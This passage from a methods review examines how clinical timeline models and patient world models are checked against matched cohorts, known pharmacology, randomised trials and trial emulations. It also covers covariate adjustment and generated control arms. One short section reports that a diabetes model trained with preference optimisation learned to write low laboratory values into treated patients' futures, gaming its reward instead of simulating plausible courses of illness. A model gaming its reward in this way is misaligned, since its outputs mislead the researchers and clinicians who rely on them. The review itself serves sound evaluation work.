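Akagi and colleagues could check only the direction of their results, because no real patient had the edited record. Other researchers look for similar real patients who had the edited value, or who received the drug, and compare their records with the simulation. They can then check the size of a change as well as its direction, for dozens of measurements at once. But the similar patients come from the same kind of records that trained the model, so the simulation and the comparison can share a bias.

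### Editing a ratio

*Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories*, first posted in February 2025 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a model called CLEF. It works on measurements as plain numbers, with no bins or vocabulary. Given a history, a future time and a condition such as a treatment, CLEF predicts one ratio for each measurement and multiplies it by the latest value:

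forecast value = ratio × latest value

If a patient's latest glucose is 240 mg/dL and the ratio for the next time step is 0.9, the forecast is 216 mg/dL. A researcher can edit these ratios, called temporal concepts in the paper. Halving the glucose ratio to 0.45 lowers the forecast to 108 mg/dL and leaves the forecasts for all other tests at that step unchanged. CLEF then uses the lower glucose value, along with the rest of the patient's history, to calculate its next set of ratios, so the edit can change later forecasts for other tests.

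Unlike the Tokyo edits, which changed the past, this edit changes only the simulated future, so it doesn't contradict the rest of the record. But it still doesn't correspond to a specific action, because insulin, fasting and liver failure can all halve a patient's glucose.

### Diabetic patients made healthier or sicker

The CLEF team ran case studies on two cohorts of patients with type 1 diabetes, one from eICU, a database of American intensive care stays, and one from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. They halved each patient's glucose to simulate a "healthier" course, doubled it to simulate a "sicker" one, and had CLEF generate ten steps. They then compared the simulated laboratory results with those of real matched healthy people, other healthy people and other patients with type 1 diabetes. "Healthy" presumably means free of diabetes, since everyone in eICU was in intensive care. They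 measured similarity with R², which is 1 when two sets of results are identical and falls as they diverge.

With glucose halved, the simulated patients resembled healthy people more than they resembled other diabetic patients. The reverse was true with glucose doubled. The paper's main text gives only these orderings, and the R² values appear in a chart.

High glucose is the main difference between diabetic patients' blood tests and other people's. In an invented example where a simulation halves a diabetic patient's glucose and changes no other value, the patient will resemble a healthy person if glucose counts towards the R², even when the model has learned nothing.

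| Test | Healthy person | Diabetic patient | Same patient, glucose halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 100 | 220 | 110 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 136 | 136 |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | 104 | 100 | 100 |
| White cells (thousand/µL) | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| R² with the healthy person | | 0.08 | 0.99 |

Rescaling the tests to comparable units would shrink the jump but not reverse it. A stricter check would exclude the edited test from the comparison and measure whether the remaining tests had moved towards healthy values.

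In the paper's one result of this kind, lowering glucose also lowered the simulated white blood cell count in both cohorts. When the team lowered white cells instead, glucose fell. Lowering both brought the simulated patients even closer to healthy people. The team links this to type 1 diabetes being an autoimmune disease, in which immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin.

The response is symmetrical, though, which suggests association rather than causation. Infection, stress and steroid drugs raise both glucose and white cell counts in hospital patients, so a model of these records would lower either one when a researcher lowers the other. A real treatment that lowers one need not lower the other. Chemotherapy, for example, can cut white cell counts drastically, but it does not cure diabetes, because most of the insulin-producing cells are already gone by the time of diagnosis.

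### Cells whose other future is known

The CLEF team also tested the model on simulated cell development, where the true counterfactual was known. They used Waddington-OT, which simulates how a cell's gene activity changes as it develops, to produce original trajectories and alternatives that split off under a different condition. They trained models on the originals only, then tested them on predicting the alternatives.

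CLEF's average error was up to 14.45% lower than the competing models' when the condition applied at the next step, and up to 63.19% lower when it applied further ahead. In sequences of 23 steps, CLEF was clearly better after step 10, the earliest point at which the two versions of a cell diverge. A model that has learned what the condition does should show an advantage there.

These percentages compare CLEF with other models, so they don't show how close it came to the truth, which was itself the output of a simulation. The other models may also have been weak. In long-range forecasts of the ordinary cell trajectories, two simple methods beat every neural network, including CLEF, and one of them assumed that nothing would change. The paper's larger headline gains, 36.01% and 65.71%, come from forecasting observed sequences, so they are evidence about forecast questions, not what-if questions.

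The cell results are still better evidence about edits than the diabetes results, because each prediction can be checked against a known answer. But they provide little evidence about patients, whose doctors choose treatments for reasons that may not be in the data. The team notes that CLEF's predictions count as counterfactual only under consistency, positivity and exchangeability, which may not hold in practice.

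### Patient state and clinical action

A timeline model predicts drug orders the same way it predicts test results. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its model, EHR-WM, is a world model, a robotics term for a system that predicts what happens next from the current state and a chosen action.

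EHR-WM divides a hospital stay into six-hour windows. The state in each window consists of ten vital signs and 32 laboratory tests, averaged over the window, plus age, sex and body mass index. The action is five yes-or-no values for whether the patient received antibiotics, intravenous fluids, vasopressors, analgesics and sedatives, without doses. The model never predicts actions, so every simulation follows a treatment plan that the user supplies.

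An encoder compresses the state into 128 numbers, called z. The model then predicts the next z from the last change in z:

next z = z + F(z, action) × (z − previous z)

F is a 128 × 128 grid of numbers that a neural network produces from the current state and the action. In a simplified version where F is a single number, the model multiplies the last change in blood pressure by F to forecast the next change. Suppose a patient's pressure has just fallen by 10 mmHg to 60. If F is 0.5 without a vasopressor and −0.8 with one, the model forecasts a further fall of 5 mmHg without the drug and a rise of 8 mmHg with it. If the pressure had instead been steady at 60, the last change would be zero and the forecast would be 60 with or without the drug. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which would matter for any stable patient being considered for treatment.

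### Five treatments in matched cohorts

To test the model's response to treatment, Lee and colleagues built a treated and an untreated cohort for each of the five classes. They matched the cohorts on patients' states before treatment, demographics and other treatments. They simulated giving the treatment to the untreated patients and compared the results with what happened to the treated ones. They describe the matching in one sentence and give no algorithm or cohort sizes, so it is hard to judge how similar the matched patients were.

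| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reduction in distance between untreated and treated cohorts after simulated treatment | 13–44% |
| Similarity in direction between simulated and observed changes (cosine, 1 = same direction) | 0.32–0.85 |
| Correlation of simulated and observed responses, same treatment | 0.40 |
| Correlation of simulated and observed responses, different treatments | 0.25 |
| The same two correlations after removing the response common to all treatments | 0.28 and −0.07 |

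The first two rows cover both MIMIC-IV and eICU, and the distance fell significantly in all ten combinations of treatment and database. The correlations are for MIMIC-IV only.

These comparisons test whether the whole pattern of vital signs and laboratory results moves as it did in real patients. A model is much less likely to pass them by luck than to pass an expected-direction check, such as whether blood pressure rises after a vasopressor. The distance also depends on the size of the response. A simulated response that had exactly the right direction but only a fifth of the right size would have a cosine and a correlation of 1, yet would close only 20% of the gap between the cohorts' averages. However, Lee and colleagues measure distance between the model's internal states, so the 13–44% can't be converted into millimetres of mercury or deaths.

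The match is modest, since a correlation of 0.40 means that the simulated response accounts for about 16% of the variation in the observed one. Much of the match is common to all treatments, because the simulated response to antibiotics also correlates at 0.25, on average, with the observed responses to other treatments. When Lee and colleagues remove the common part, this average drops to −0.07, but the drop may come from arithmetic rather than a sharper separation between treatments. If the common part is the average of the five responses, the five remainders sum to zero, and the four mismatched correlations must average roughly minus a quarter of the matched one. The matched correlation is 0.28 after the removal, which gives −0.07.

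Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.017. Five treatments can be paired with five responses in 120 ways, and 2/120 is 0.017, so probably only one wrong pairing did as well as the right one. For a test with five items, this is reasonably good evidence that the model distinguishes between treatments, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned what the drugs do.

The circumstances that lead doctors to give each of these drugs also affect the patient's measurements. Doctors often start sedatives when they put a patient on a ventilator, which changes oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. Ventilation isn't among EHR-WM's five actions, so the observed "response to sedatives" includes the response to the ventilator. Analgesics often follow surgery, so the observed response to them includes recovery from the operation. A model could learn a different and accurate pattern for every drug class even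 if much of each pattern was caused by something other than the drug. Lee and colleagues say that their rollouts "should not be interpreted as causal treatment effects".

### Two wrong answers that agree

In the invented hospital from the second section, a life-saving drug looks harmful because the records leave out severity. A researcher could train a perfect timeline model on those records, simulate the drug in the untreated patients, and compare their simulated futures with the real outcomes of treated patients whose records match.

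| | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| Untreated patients, as recorded | 14.3% |
| Untreated patients, drug simulated | 23.2% |
| Matched patients who received the drug | 23.2% |
| Untreated patients, if doctors had given them the drug | 8.6% |

The simulated risk exactly matches the risk in the real patients, but neither is the risk the untreated patients would have had on the drug. Of the 560 untreated patients, 480 were mildly ill, so the drug would have cut the group's overall risk to 8.6%. A model that correctly predicted 8.6% would fail this check by nearly 15 percentage points. The cruder expected-direction check would work better here, because a doctor who knew the drug worked would notice that simulated deaths went up.

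This happens because the check is close to a forecasting test. The model and the matched cohort both estimate how patients with a given record fare after doctors give them the drug. If both use the same information, agreement shows that the model has learned to predict those outcomes well, but inferring the drug's effect from them still requires the exchangeability assumption. Fan and colleagues complain that the field lacks benchmarks that test counterfactual claims instead of forecasting or reconstruction, and matched cohorts only partly fill that gap.

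Matching can lose even recorded information. Suppose one patient has a steady blood pressure of 70 for six hours, while another has 73 for five hours and then drops to 55. Both average 70 over the six-hour window, so EHR-WM's state shows the same pressure for both, but doctors are much more likely to give the second patient a vasopressor. History can matter as well as the current state, so *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) uses a matched-history analysis to find differences in patients' courses that simpler models miss because they keep only a compact summary of the patient.

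Individual matches are poorer still. In an *ICare-DT* experiment, researchers kept a patient's first six hours in intensive care but replaced the later hours with those of the patient whose state at hour six was most similar according to the model. This lowered the AUC of the model's vital-sign forecasts by 0.111 to 0.185 across 12 settings. Even without a model, the patient's own last reading predicted better than the other patient's, by about the same margin. Two patients who look alike at hour six can be quite different by hour twelve. Averaging over many pairs cancels random differences, but it doesn't remove any difference that led doctors to treat one patient and not the other.

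### Patients at the same decision

A better comparison would start from a decision that doctors faced for both groups. Hernán and Robins call this emulating a target trial. The researcher writes down the trial that would answer the question, then selects records as if recruiting for it. To study vasopressors, the researcher might select every patient whose blood pressure stays below a set level after fluids. Some of these patients get the drug within an hour of first meeting that criterion and others don't, and the researcher follows both groups from the time they first met it.

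Comparing patients from different starting points can make a drug with no effect appear to save lives. In an invented example, 1,000 patients are admitted and 10% of those still alive die each day. On the third day, doctors give the drug to half of the 810 survivors. Counting from admission, 41% of treated patients and 60% of the others die within seven days. The rates differ because patients had to survive two days to receive the drug. A simulation that correctly showed no effect would disagree with these results. Counting only from the third day through the seventh, 41% of both groups die. Lee and colleagues matched on the state before treatment, which gives the treated patients a sensible starting point, but they don't explain how they chose the corresponding window for patients who never got the drug.

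The untreated group should also contain only people who could have been treated. A patient who is allergic to the drug or has declined intensive care may match a treated patient on every vital sign, but the drug was not an option for that patient. The researcher also has to define "untreated". Many patients who get no vasopressor in the first hour get one in the third, so their records don't match a simulation that withholds the drug for two days.

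None of this reveals unrecorded differences in how sick patients were. A stricter check also matches patients on information the model never received, such as nurses' notes or a senior doctor's written assessment. If the simulated and real responses still agree, the agreement is stronger evidence, because the extra matching has removed at least one possible source of shared bias. If the real treated patients now do better than the simulated ones, the model has probably mistaken a sign of illness for an effect of the drug.

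A randomised trial solves the problem by chance allocation. For simulators that researchers test against trials, *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) proposes an "intervention-blind" control, a second copy of the simulator trained without any information about the treatment. The full model's skill is then

skill = 1 − (error of the full model / error of the blind model)

where the error is the average squared difference from the real result. A skill of zero means that knowing the treatment didn't improve the prediction. A similar control would be useful for matched cohorts, because it would show how much of the agreement comes from the simulated drug and how much from patients simply continuing as they were. With ordinary records, though, a positive skill would still be ambiguous. In the invented hospital, knowing who received the drug improves the forecast of deaths,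 so the full model would beat the blind one while having the effect of the drug backwards.

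## Comparison with known drug effects and randomised trials

Pharmacology and randomised trials provide a check that doesn't depend on the kind of records used to train the model, whereas a comparison with matched patients does. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so a model that simulates higher blood sugar after insulin is wrong, even if it fits the hospital's data well. Timeline models have passed some of these checks, but they tend to fail on the measurement that a drug is meant to correct.

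### Ten comparisons in one model

*FlatASCEND* reports ten such checks on a timeline model with 14.5 million parameters, a tenth as many as the Tokyo model. The smaller model was trained on hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, and sorts each laboratory result into one of five bins.

For each drug, the program takes patients who received it and cuts their records just before the first dose. It then forks each record into a drug arm and a comparator arm, using the protocol described earlier. It averages the rollouts in each arm and takes the difference, which gives one number per patient. The main statistics use only these numbers, from 500 patients per comparison (443 for steroids in sepsis).

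For laboratory tests, the effect is a change in the average bin, on a scale from 1 to 5. An effect of +0.119 is equivalent to about one result in eight moving up by one bin. For deaths, the effect is a difference in percentage points.

| Drug and outcome | Simulated effect (95% interval) | Paper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots) | +0.052 (0.038 to 0.066) | Right, known mechanism |
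| Steroid, glucose | +0.119 (0.104 to 0.133) | Right, known mechanism |
| Furosemide compared with spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 (−0.071 to −0.050) | Right, known mechanism |
| Diuretic, potassium | −0.040 (−0.050 to −0.030) | Right, known mechanism |
| Vasopressor, death | +6.9 points (6.2 to 7.6) | Right, as a prescribing pattern |
| Statin in sepsis, death | −0.4 points (−0.5 to −0.2) | Right, close to a trial that found no benefit |
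| Insulin, glucose | +0.104 (0.092 to 0.117) | Wrong |
| Any anticoagulant, INR | −0.011 (−0.029 to 0.007) | Wrong |
| Steroid in sepsis, death | +1.4 points (1.1 to 1.8) | Wrong |
| Statin, glucose (no effect expected) | +0.012 (0.005 to 0.020) | Wrong |

The program also subtracts each patient's average result before the cut from both arms. The paper presents this as a control for differences that existed before treatment, but both arms start from the same record, so the baseline cancels out:

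(drug − baseline) − (comparator − baseline) = drug − comparator

The subtraction therefore can't remove any confounding from the model's response to the drug entry.

### Six right answers or four

The paper counts six simulated effects as having the correct direction, and Lyu and colleagues repeat that figure in their survey of earlier work. Two of the six are doubtful. In one, the model simulated a death rate 6.9 percentage points higher after a vasopressor, and the paper marks this as correct because the records show that doctors give vasopressors to sicker patients. But a doctor asking what the drug would do to a patient would take the result to mean that it kills about one patient in fourteen.

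The paper judges two of its statin results by different standards. The SAILS trial had found that statins did not reduce deaths in sepsis, and the model simulated a small reduction (p = 0.0001), which the paper accepts as compatible with no effect. But it counts a small simulated rise in glucose after a statin (p = 0.002) as a failure, because it expected no effect there. The model got four of ten results right if any significant departure from zero is an error, and six if a tiny effect counts as no effect. Six is also the paper's total, but here the statin and glucose result replaces the vasopressor one.

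Four is the fairer count, because only in those four did the model move a measurement in the direction that the drug's mechanism predicts. Neither count is impressive, since ten coin tosses give six or more heads 38% of the time. The paper also pools 26 comparisons from two datasets and finds 20 correct, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.003). But some of the 26 analyse the same drug and outcome by different methods, so they are not all independent.

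Which comparisons the model got right matters more than how many. Steroids raise glucose and diuretics such as furosemide lower potassium as side effects. Doctors seldom prescribe a steroid because of a patient's glucose, so before treatment the patients who get one have fairly similar glucose to those who don't. Doctors prescribe insulin because glucose is high, and the model learned that an insulin entry goes with high glucose and simulated nearly as large a rise after insulin as after steroids. Warfarin is supposed to raise the INR, but doctors start it because of a clot or an irregular heartbeat, not because the INR is low.

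Lyu and colleagues found the same division in their intensive care model, using prespecified checks. The model reproduced drugs' side effects, and its predictions barely changed with an inert drug. As described earlier, it failed on the values that doctors were trying to correct.

The comparison of furosemide with spironolactone is probably the most convincing of the ten. Both are diuretics, so their users are more alike than treated and untreated patients are. Doctors also avoid spironolactone when potassium is already high, because it makes the body retain potassium. That habit alone would associate spironolactone with lower potassium. The model instead simulated lower potassium after furosemide than after spironolactone, as pharmacology predicts.

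Some of the four wrong answers are weaker evidence against the model than the insulin result. The anticoagulant entry covers several drugs, including heparin, which hardly changes the INR, so the entry doesn't describe a single treatment and violates the consistency assumption. Large trials have disagreed about whether steroids save lives in septic shock, which makes the simulated 1.4-point rise in deaths hard to judge. Long trials have found that statins raise blood sugar slightly, although a few days in hospital are probably too short for this effect to appear.

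### Two hundred rollouts are not two hundred patients

The warfarin result shows how easily simulation can produce a small p-value. When the team pooled all the rollouts from 200 patients, warfarin's effect on the INR had a p-value below 0.0001. With one number per patient, the same 200 patients gave p = 0.717, and 1,500 patients gave p = 0.0002.

As an invented example, suppose a drug entry raises the average simulated result by 0.03 bins across 200 patients, with 200 rollouts per patient in each arm. The effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 between patients, and single rollouts have a standard deviation of 1.

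| Analysis | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 40,000 rollouts per arm | √(1/40,000 + 1/40,000) = 0.007 | 0.00002 |
| One number per patient, 200 patients | 0.5/√200 = 0.035 | 0.40 |

The pooled analysis treats 200 simulated futures of one woman as 200 different women. Extra rollouts make the estimate of her risk more precise, but they add no information about other patients. Rollouts are easy to generate, so a researcher who pools them can make almost any difference statistically significant by generating more.

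The mean difference in the warfarin check was +0.0049, about a tenth of the +0.052 in the main results table above. An effect of +0.052 with such a narrow interval should have been obvious in 200 patients, so the two analyses probably measured different things.

The p-values did not separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Nine of the ten comparisons were significant, including three of the four wrong ones. The insulin comparison had a p-value below 0.001, but the estimated effect was in the wrong direction.

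### Shuffled histories and unfamiliar hospitals

The team also tested whether the simulated drug effects depend on the patient's history. They shuffled all but the first two entries before the fork and repeated three comparisons with 200 patients and 100 rollouts per arm.

| Comparison | History in order | History shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid, glucose | +0.155 | +0.077 |
| Diuretic, potassium | −0.048 | −0.022 |
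| Insulin, glucose | +0.047 | +0.054 |

Shuffling halved the two correct effects and left the insulin error about the same. The paper takes this as evidence that the model uses the patient's clinical context when it simulates a drug's mechanism, while the insulin error is a general pattern learned from the training data.

That is a reasonable reading of three results, but the test can't separate drug effects from confounding in general. A shuffled record still contains a diagnosis of diabetes and every past glucose result, and loses only their order. Some confounded associations also depend on order. For example, doctors start vasopressors when blood pressure is falling, and a model can detect a fall only if the readings are in sequence. Shuffling might therefore weaken that association as much as it weakened the steroid effect.

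The model did badly when the team applied it, without further training, to eICU, a set of records from 208 American hospitals. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely entries it is choosing between, rose from 6.3 to 776. Random guessing would have scored 220, the number of entries in the vocabulary. Diagnoses make up 18.1% of the entries in eICU and 1.5% in the Boston data, and the model kept predicting entries as if the records came from Boston. About half an hour of further training on eICU reduced the perplexity to 27.4. The team did not repeat the drug comparisons on eICU, so the results don't show whether the steroid effect would persist there or whether the insulin error would grow.

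On Stanford outpatients, a model of the same design predicted the correct direction for five of seven effects, but none of them was significant. Its rollouts covered a median of 10 days, compared with 154 in the real records, so it could hardly have simulated effects that take months to appear.

Realistic output does not show whether a model simulates drug effects correctly. On several measures of overall realism, a program that picks each entry based only on the one before it matched or beat the model, even though it cannot take account of a patient's history when it simulates a drug.

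### Training a model towards the right answers

If a model gets drug effects wrong, one could reward it for getting them right. The team tried this on an earlier version of the model, trained on a private registry of 61,000 patients with diabetes. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour outputs with higher scores, and scored the outputs on their simulated laboratory results.

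The model predicted the right direction of effect in all three drug comparisons before this training and in none afterwards. The odds ratio for GLP-1 drugs compared with sulphonylureas, an older class of diabetes drug, went from 0.98, a very small effect in the expected direction, to 2.03, in the wrong direction. The model had learned to insert low test results into the treated patients' futures without simulating a plausible course of illness that would lead to them.

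The team blames circularity, since the reward and the test both measured laboratory results. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that exploits a reward should look better on a test that measures the same thing, and this one looked worse. The team's proposal to train on laboratory results and test on events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths is still sensible, because a model can't improve those outcomes by writing in a low test result.

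### A model trained on volunteers

A model trained on a research cohort instead of routine care records has matched trial results much better. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) trained HealthFormer on data from more than 15,000 people, covering 667 measurements, from blood tests and body scans to sleep, diet and gut bacteria. For each of 41 comparisons from published randomised trials, they generated a population that resembled the trial's participants and added the treatment to its records. The simulated effect had the right direction in all 41 and fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval in 30.

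Even if the trials had tested only obvious effects, a model would be unlikely to get 41 directions right by guessing. The predicted effect sizes are less accurate. If the model had predicted every true effect exactly, about 39 of the 41 predictions should have fallen inside the intervals, and even an inaccurate prediction can fall inside a wide interval.

The way the cohort gathers data may explain part of the success. Researchers measure the volunteers on a schedule, so a glucose result doesn't imply that a doctor was worried about glucose, as it often does in a hospital record. But doctors still chose the volunteers' drugs, and someone who starts a statin after one unusually high cholesterol result would probably have a lower result next time even without the drug.

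Lutsker and colleagues also predicted how individuals changed during a six-month nutrition trial with 200 participants. Predicted and observed changes in diastolic blood pressure had a correlation of 0.78. But the model received six months of glucose readings and diet logs from the trial, along with any clinical measurements taken during that time. When it received only measurements from before the trial, the average correlation for the main outcomes fell from 0.64 to 0.39. Accurate forecasts of how participants changed also don't show how much of the change the diet caused.

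### How close careful analyses of records come to trials

A timeline model can be useful without matching trials perfectly, as conventional studies of medical records are. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) measured how closely such studies can match trials. Their project, RCT-DUPLICATE, used American insurance claims to copy the designs of 32 drug trials. For each trial, the team picked patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs, and matched the groups on more than 100 characteristics. They registered each protocol before looking at outcomes.

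In the examples below, a ratio of 0.87 means that the event rate was 13% lower with the drug than with the comparator.

| Trial | Trial result | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
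| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In LEADER, the raw comparison made the drug look more than three times as effective as it was, and adjustment removed most of the error. In SAVOR-TIMI, adjustment removed only part of the error. Its comparison group took a much cheaper class of drugs, and Wang and Schneeweiss had expected bias from income and social circumstances, which claims data capture poorly. IMPACT required patients to stop their usual treatment when they joined, which has no equivalent in ordinary practice.

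Across all the trials, the correlation between the trial results and the claims analyses was 0.82, and 66% of the adjusted estimates fell inside the trial's confidence interval. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The claims analyses did not tend to over- or underestimate effects overall, but individual estimates could differ widely from the trial result. If a trial finds that a drug cuts events by 20%, the spread of differences implies that the claims analysis could plausibly show anything from a 45% cut to an 18% rise.

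The team had selected trials that claims data could emulate, so these figures are optimistic. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 pairs of trials and emulations from a much wider range of studies. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs with closely matched designs. Half of the pairs used claims data, and only 11 used electronic records or other routinely collected data.

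These results give a rough upper limit on what a timeline model could learn about drug effects from ordinary records. The limit might be a little higher for hospital records, which contain test results and drugs given on the ward. Insurance claims lack both, so Wang and Schneeweiss had to start their emulations of three hospital trials at discharge, after some of the drugs' benefit had already occurred.

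In trial-emulation studies such as RCT-DUPLICATE, researchers chose a comparator whose users resembled the drug's users, checked that the matched groups were similar, and dropped trials that the data couldn't support. Forcing a drug entry into a prompt includes none of these steps, and a timeline model will continue the prompt even if the RCT-DUPLICATE team would have rejected the comparison.

### How much the treatment adds to a prediction

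A simulator can predict trial results quite accurately without any information about drugs, because trials of a given disease tend to have similar outcomes and placebo-controlled trials tend to find larger differences than trials comparing two drugs. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* therefore scores simulators against blind copies of themselves, using the skill formula from the previous section, and calls the result interventional skill.

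The benchmark contains 9,996 comparisons from 7,207 trials in the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Each is the difference between a treated and a comparison group on the trial's main outcome. A simulator trained on results posted before 2023 predicted 878 later differences in event rates, and the test compared its predictions with those of language models that read the trial protocols. The first two columns of figures show how much each system reduces error compared with always guessing the average effect.

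| System | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |

Showing the treatment to Sonnet 5, the frontier model in the test, reduced the share of error remaining from 54% to 43%, which gives a score of about 0.20 (1 − 43/54). Noise in the trial results limits the best possible score to about 0.82. The registry simulator predicted slightly better without the treatment, which the paper interprets as no skill, since the extra text only added noise. All four systems would look competent if tested on accuracy alone.

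The scores understate how much the systems have learned about drugs in one respect, because a protocol with the drug's name removed still contains information about the treatment. Haiku 4.5 named the right class of drug 45% of the time from the remaining description of the patients and the outcome, compared with 2% by chance.

The language models may have read about the trials during training, which could raise their scores. Llama 3.1's documented training cutoff is December 2023. Its skill was 0.01 on 217 comparisons from trials that finished and reported after that date, compared with 0.10 on the rest, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether this drop is real. No trial in the test was recent enough to check Sonnet 5 in the same way.

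These systems predict a group's average result from a description of the trial. Unlike timeline models, they do not simulate individual patients. The same control could work for a timeline model, although the paper notes that no public benchmark pairs patient-level records with trial results. A hospital group could choose trials whose outcomes appear in its records and simulate both arms for patients who would have been eligible. It would also train a blind copy of the model on records in which "drug started" replaces every drug name, then compare both models' predictions with the published trial results.

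In a trial of one drug against another, the blind copy's two prompts would be identical, so its predictions would differ only by sampling noise. In a trial against placebo, it would predict whatever usually follows the start of any drug, which in a hospital is often a worse course. The skill score would then show how much the drug's name adds beyond this general sign of illness. The blind copy would need an audit like the one above, since a series of INR tests after an unnamed drug reveals that the drug is warfarin.

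Even with trial results as the target, positive skill would not show that a model predicts drug effects well. Suppose a drug cuts deaths by four percentage points in a trial, the blind copy predicts a rise of two points, and the full model predicts a rise of one. The squared errors are 36 and 25, so the skill is 0.31, although the full model wrongly predicts that the drug increases deaths. Predicting no effect would have given a squared error of 16, so a fair report would also compare the model with that prediction.

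### Forecasts inside a randomised trial

Timeline models forecast well under ordinary care, and there is a way to use that strength in a trial without relying on the model for the drug's effect. In prognostic covariate adjustment, known as PROCOVA, researchers train a model on patients from earlier control groups. When a new trial randomises its patients, the model gives each of them a score, which is the outcome it forecasts without the drug. The analysis then includes the score as an ordinary adjustment variable:

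outcome = constant + effect × treatment + weight × score + noise

The score can explain variation between patients, which makes the treatment effect easier to see. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) states that if the correlation between score and outcome is ρ, the variance of the estimated effect falls to about (1 − ρ²) times its value without the score. With a correlation of 0.4, the variance falls by 16%, so a trial that needed 500 patients would need about 420. In a reanalysis of an Alzheimer's trial called AWARE, such a score lowered the unexplained variance by about 9% to 15%.

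A bad model doesn't bias the result, because its forecasts use only information from before treatment, and patients are assigned to the drug at random. Suppose patients on placebo lose eight points on a memory scale and patients on the drug lose five, and the model forecasts that both groups would lose 13 points on average without the drug. The forecasts are five points too pessimistic in both groups, so the estimated benefit is still three points. If the forecasts were pure noise, they would not make the trial more precise, but its result would still be valid.

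In PROCOVA, randomisation provides the exchangeability that hospital records lack, and the model is used only to forecast outcomes. The European Medicines Agency endorsed the method in 2022 for later-stage trials with continuous outcomes.

### Generated control patients

A bolder design uses the same forecasts in place of a control group. Researchers give every patient the drug and subtract each patient's forecast from their actual outcome. In the memory example, the drug would appear to save eight points instead of three, because there is no control group to cancel out the model's error. Yang points out that good predictions on past patients don't guarantee a small error in the new trial, since standards of care and ways of measuring outcomes change. Without a control group, researchers can't detect the error from the trial's own data.

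In *Evaluating Virtual-Control-Augmented Trials for Reproducing Treatment Effects from Original RCTs*, Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues (2025) tried a more cautious version on two completed stroke trials, IST (19,435 patients) and IST3 (3,035 patients). They kept all the treated patients but only the first part of the control group. They trained two generators, CTGAN and TVAE, on those real controls and filled the rest of the group with generated patients. Both generators produce one row of data per patient, so they are much simpler than timeline models.

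The table gives the difference in the rate of death or dependency, in percentage points, averaged over 999 generated versions of each trial.

| Trial and real controls kept | CTGAN | TVAE | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST, all | −1.2 | −1.2 | ±1.4 |
| IST, first 1,000 | +0.4 | −0.3 | ±1.4 |
| IST, first 5,000 | −2.0 | −2.8 | ±1.4 |
| IST3, all | +1.4 | +1.4 | ±3.4 |
| IST3, first 380 | +1.9 | +2.1 | ±3.4 |
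| IST3, first 760 | +1.7 | +2.0 | ±3.4 |

Neither original trial had found a significant effect on this outcome. IST showed a significant benefit with both generators when half of its control group was generated. When 90% was generated, CTGAN reversed the direction of the effect. Fernandes and colleagues write that every trial became significant when half its controls were generated, but their figures support this only for IST, as the IST3 effects are well within their margins of error. They label these margins as standard errors, although the trials' sizes and the paper's formula show that they are half-widths of 95% intervals.

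They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 random selections of real controls. In the worst case, 64% of the resulting trials showed a significant effect, some in favour of the treatment and some against it, and 22% had a confidence interval that didn't overlap the original one.

The precision is overstated for the same reason as in the pooled warfarin analysis. With 1,000 real controls, the rate of a common outcome is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The generated patients can't reduce that uncertainty because they are modelled on the same 1,000 people, including any chance differences between them and the wider patient population. Counting the generated patients as real ones shrinks the reported uncertainty to about one point either way, as if there were nearly 10,000 real controls.

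A timeline model could bring in information from millions of other patients, which these generators could not. It would also bring in their circumstances, such as the death rates of an earlier year or another hospital's habits. The researchers could correct for this by keeping some real controls and measuring how far the model's forecasts miss for them:

effect = average of (outcome − forecast) in treated patients − average of (outcome − forecast) in real controls

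This estimate uses no generated patients, and its precision depends on the number of real controls. It is nearly the same calculation as PROCOVA, which estimates how much weight to give the forecast instead of subtracting it in full. Generating control patients therefore gives researchers who don't trust the model's average forecast nothing they couldn't get by forecasting outcomes for the real ones.

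## Tests on simulated patients whose true answer is known

Trials and hospital records never show the same patient's future both with and without a drug. In a simulator with hand-written rules, a researcher can run the same virtual patient twice and change only the treatment. The researcher then trains a model on the kind of data a hospital would have, uses it to predict the patient's future under the other treatment, and measures the error. Other tests are semi-simulated and combine real patients' measurements with simulated treatments and outcomes, so the treatment effects are known.

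Between 2018 and 2024, machine-learning researchers used such tests to compare networks designed for causal questions. Newer methods have replaced most of these networks, but anyone who wants to use a timeline model in the same way can learn from the networks' failures.

### One virtual patient, two treatment plans

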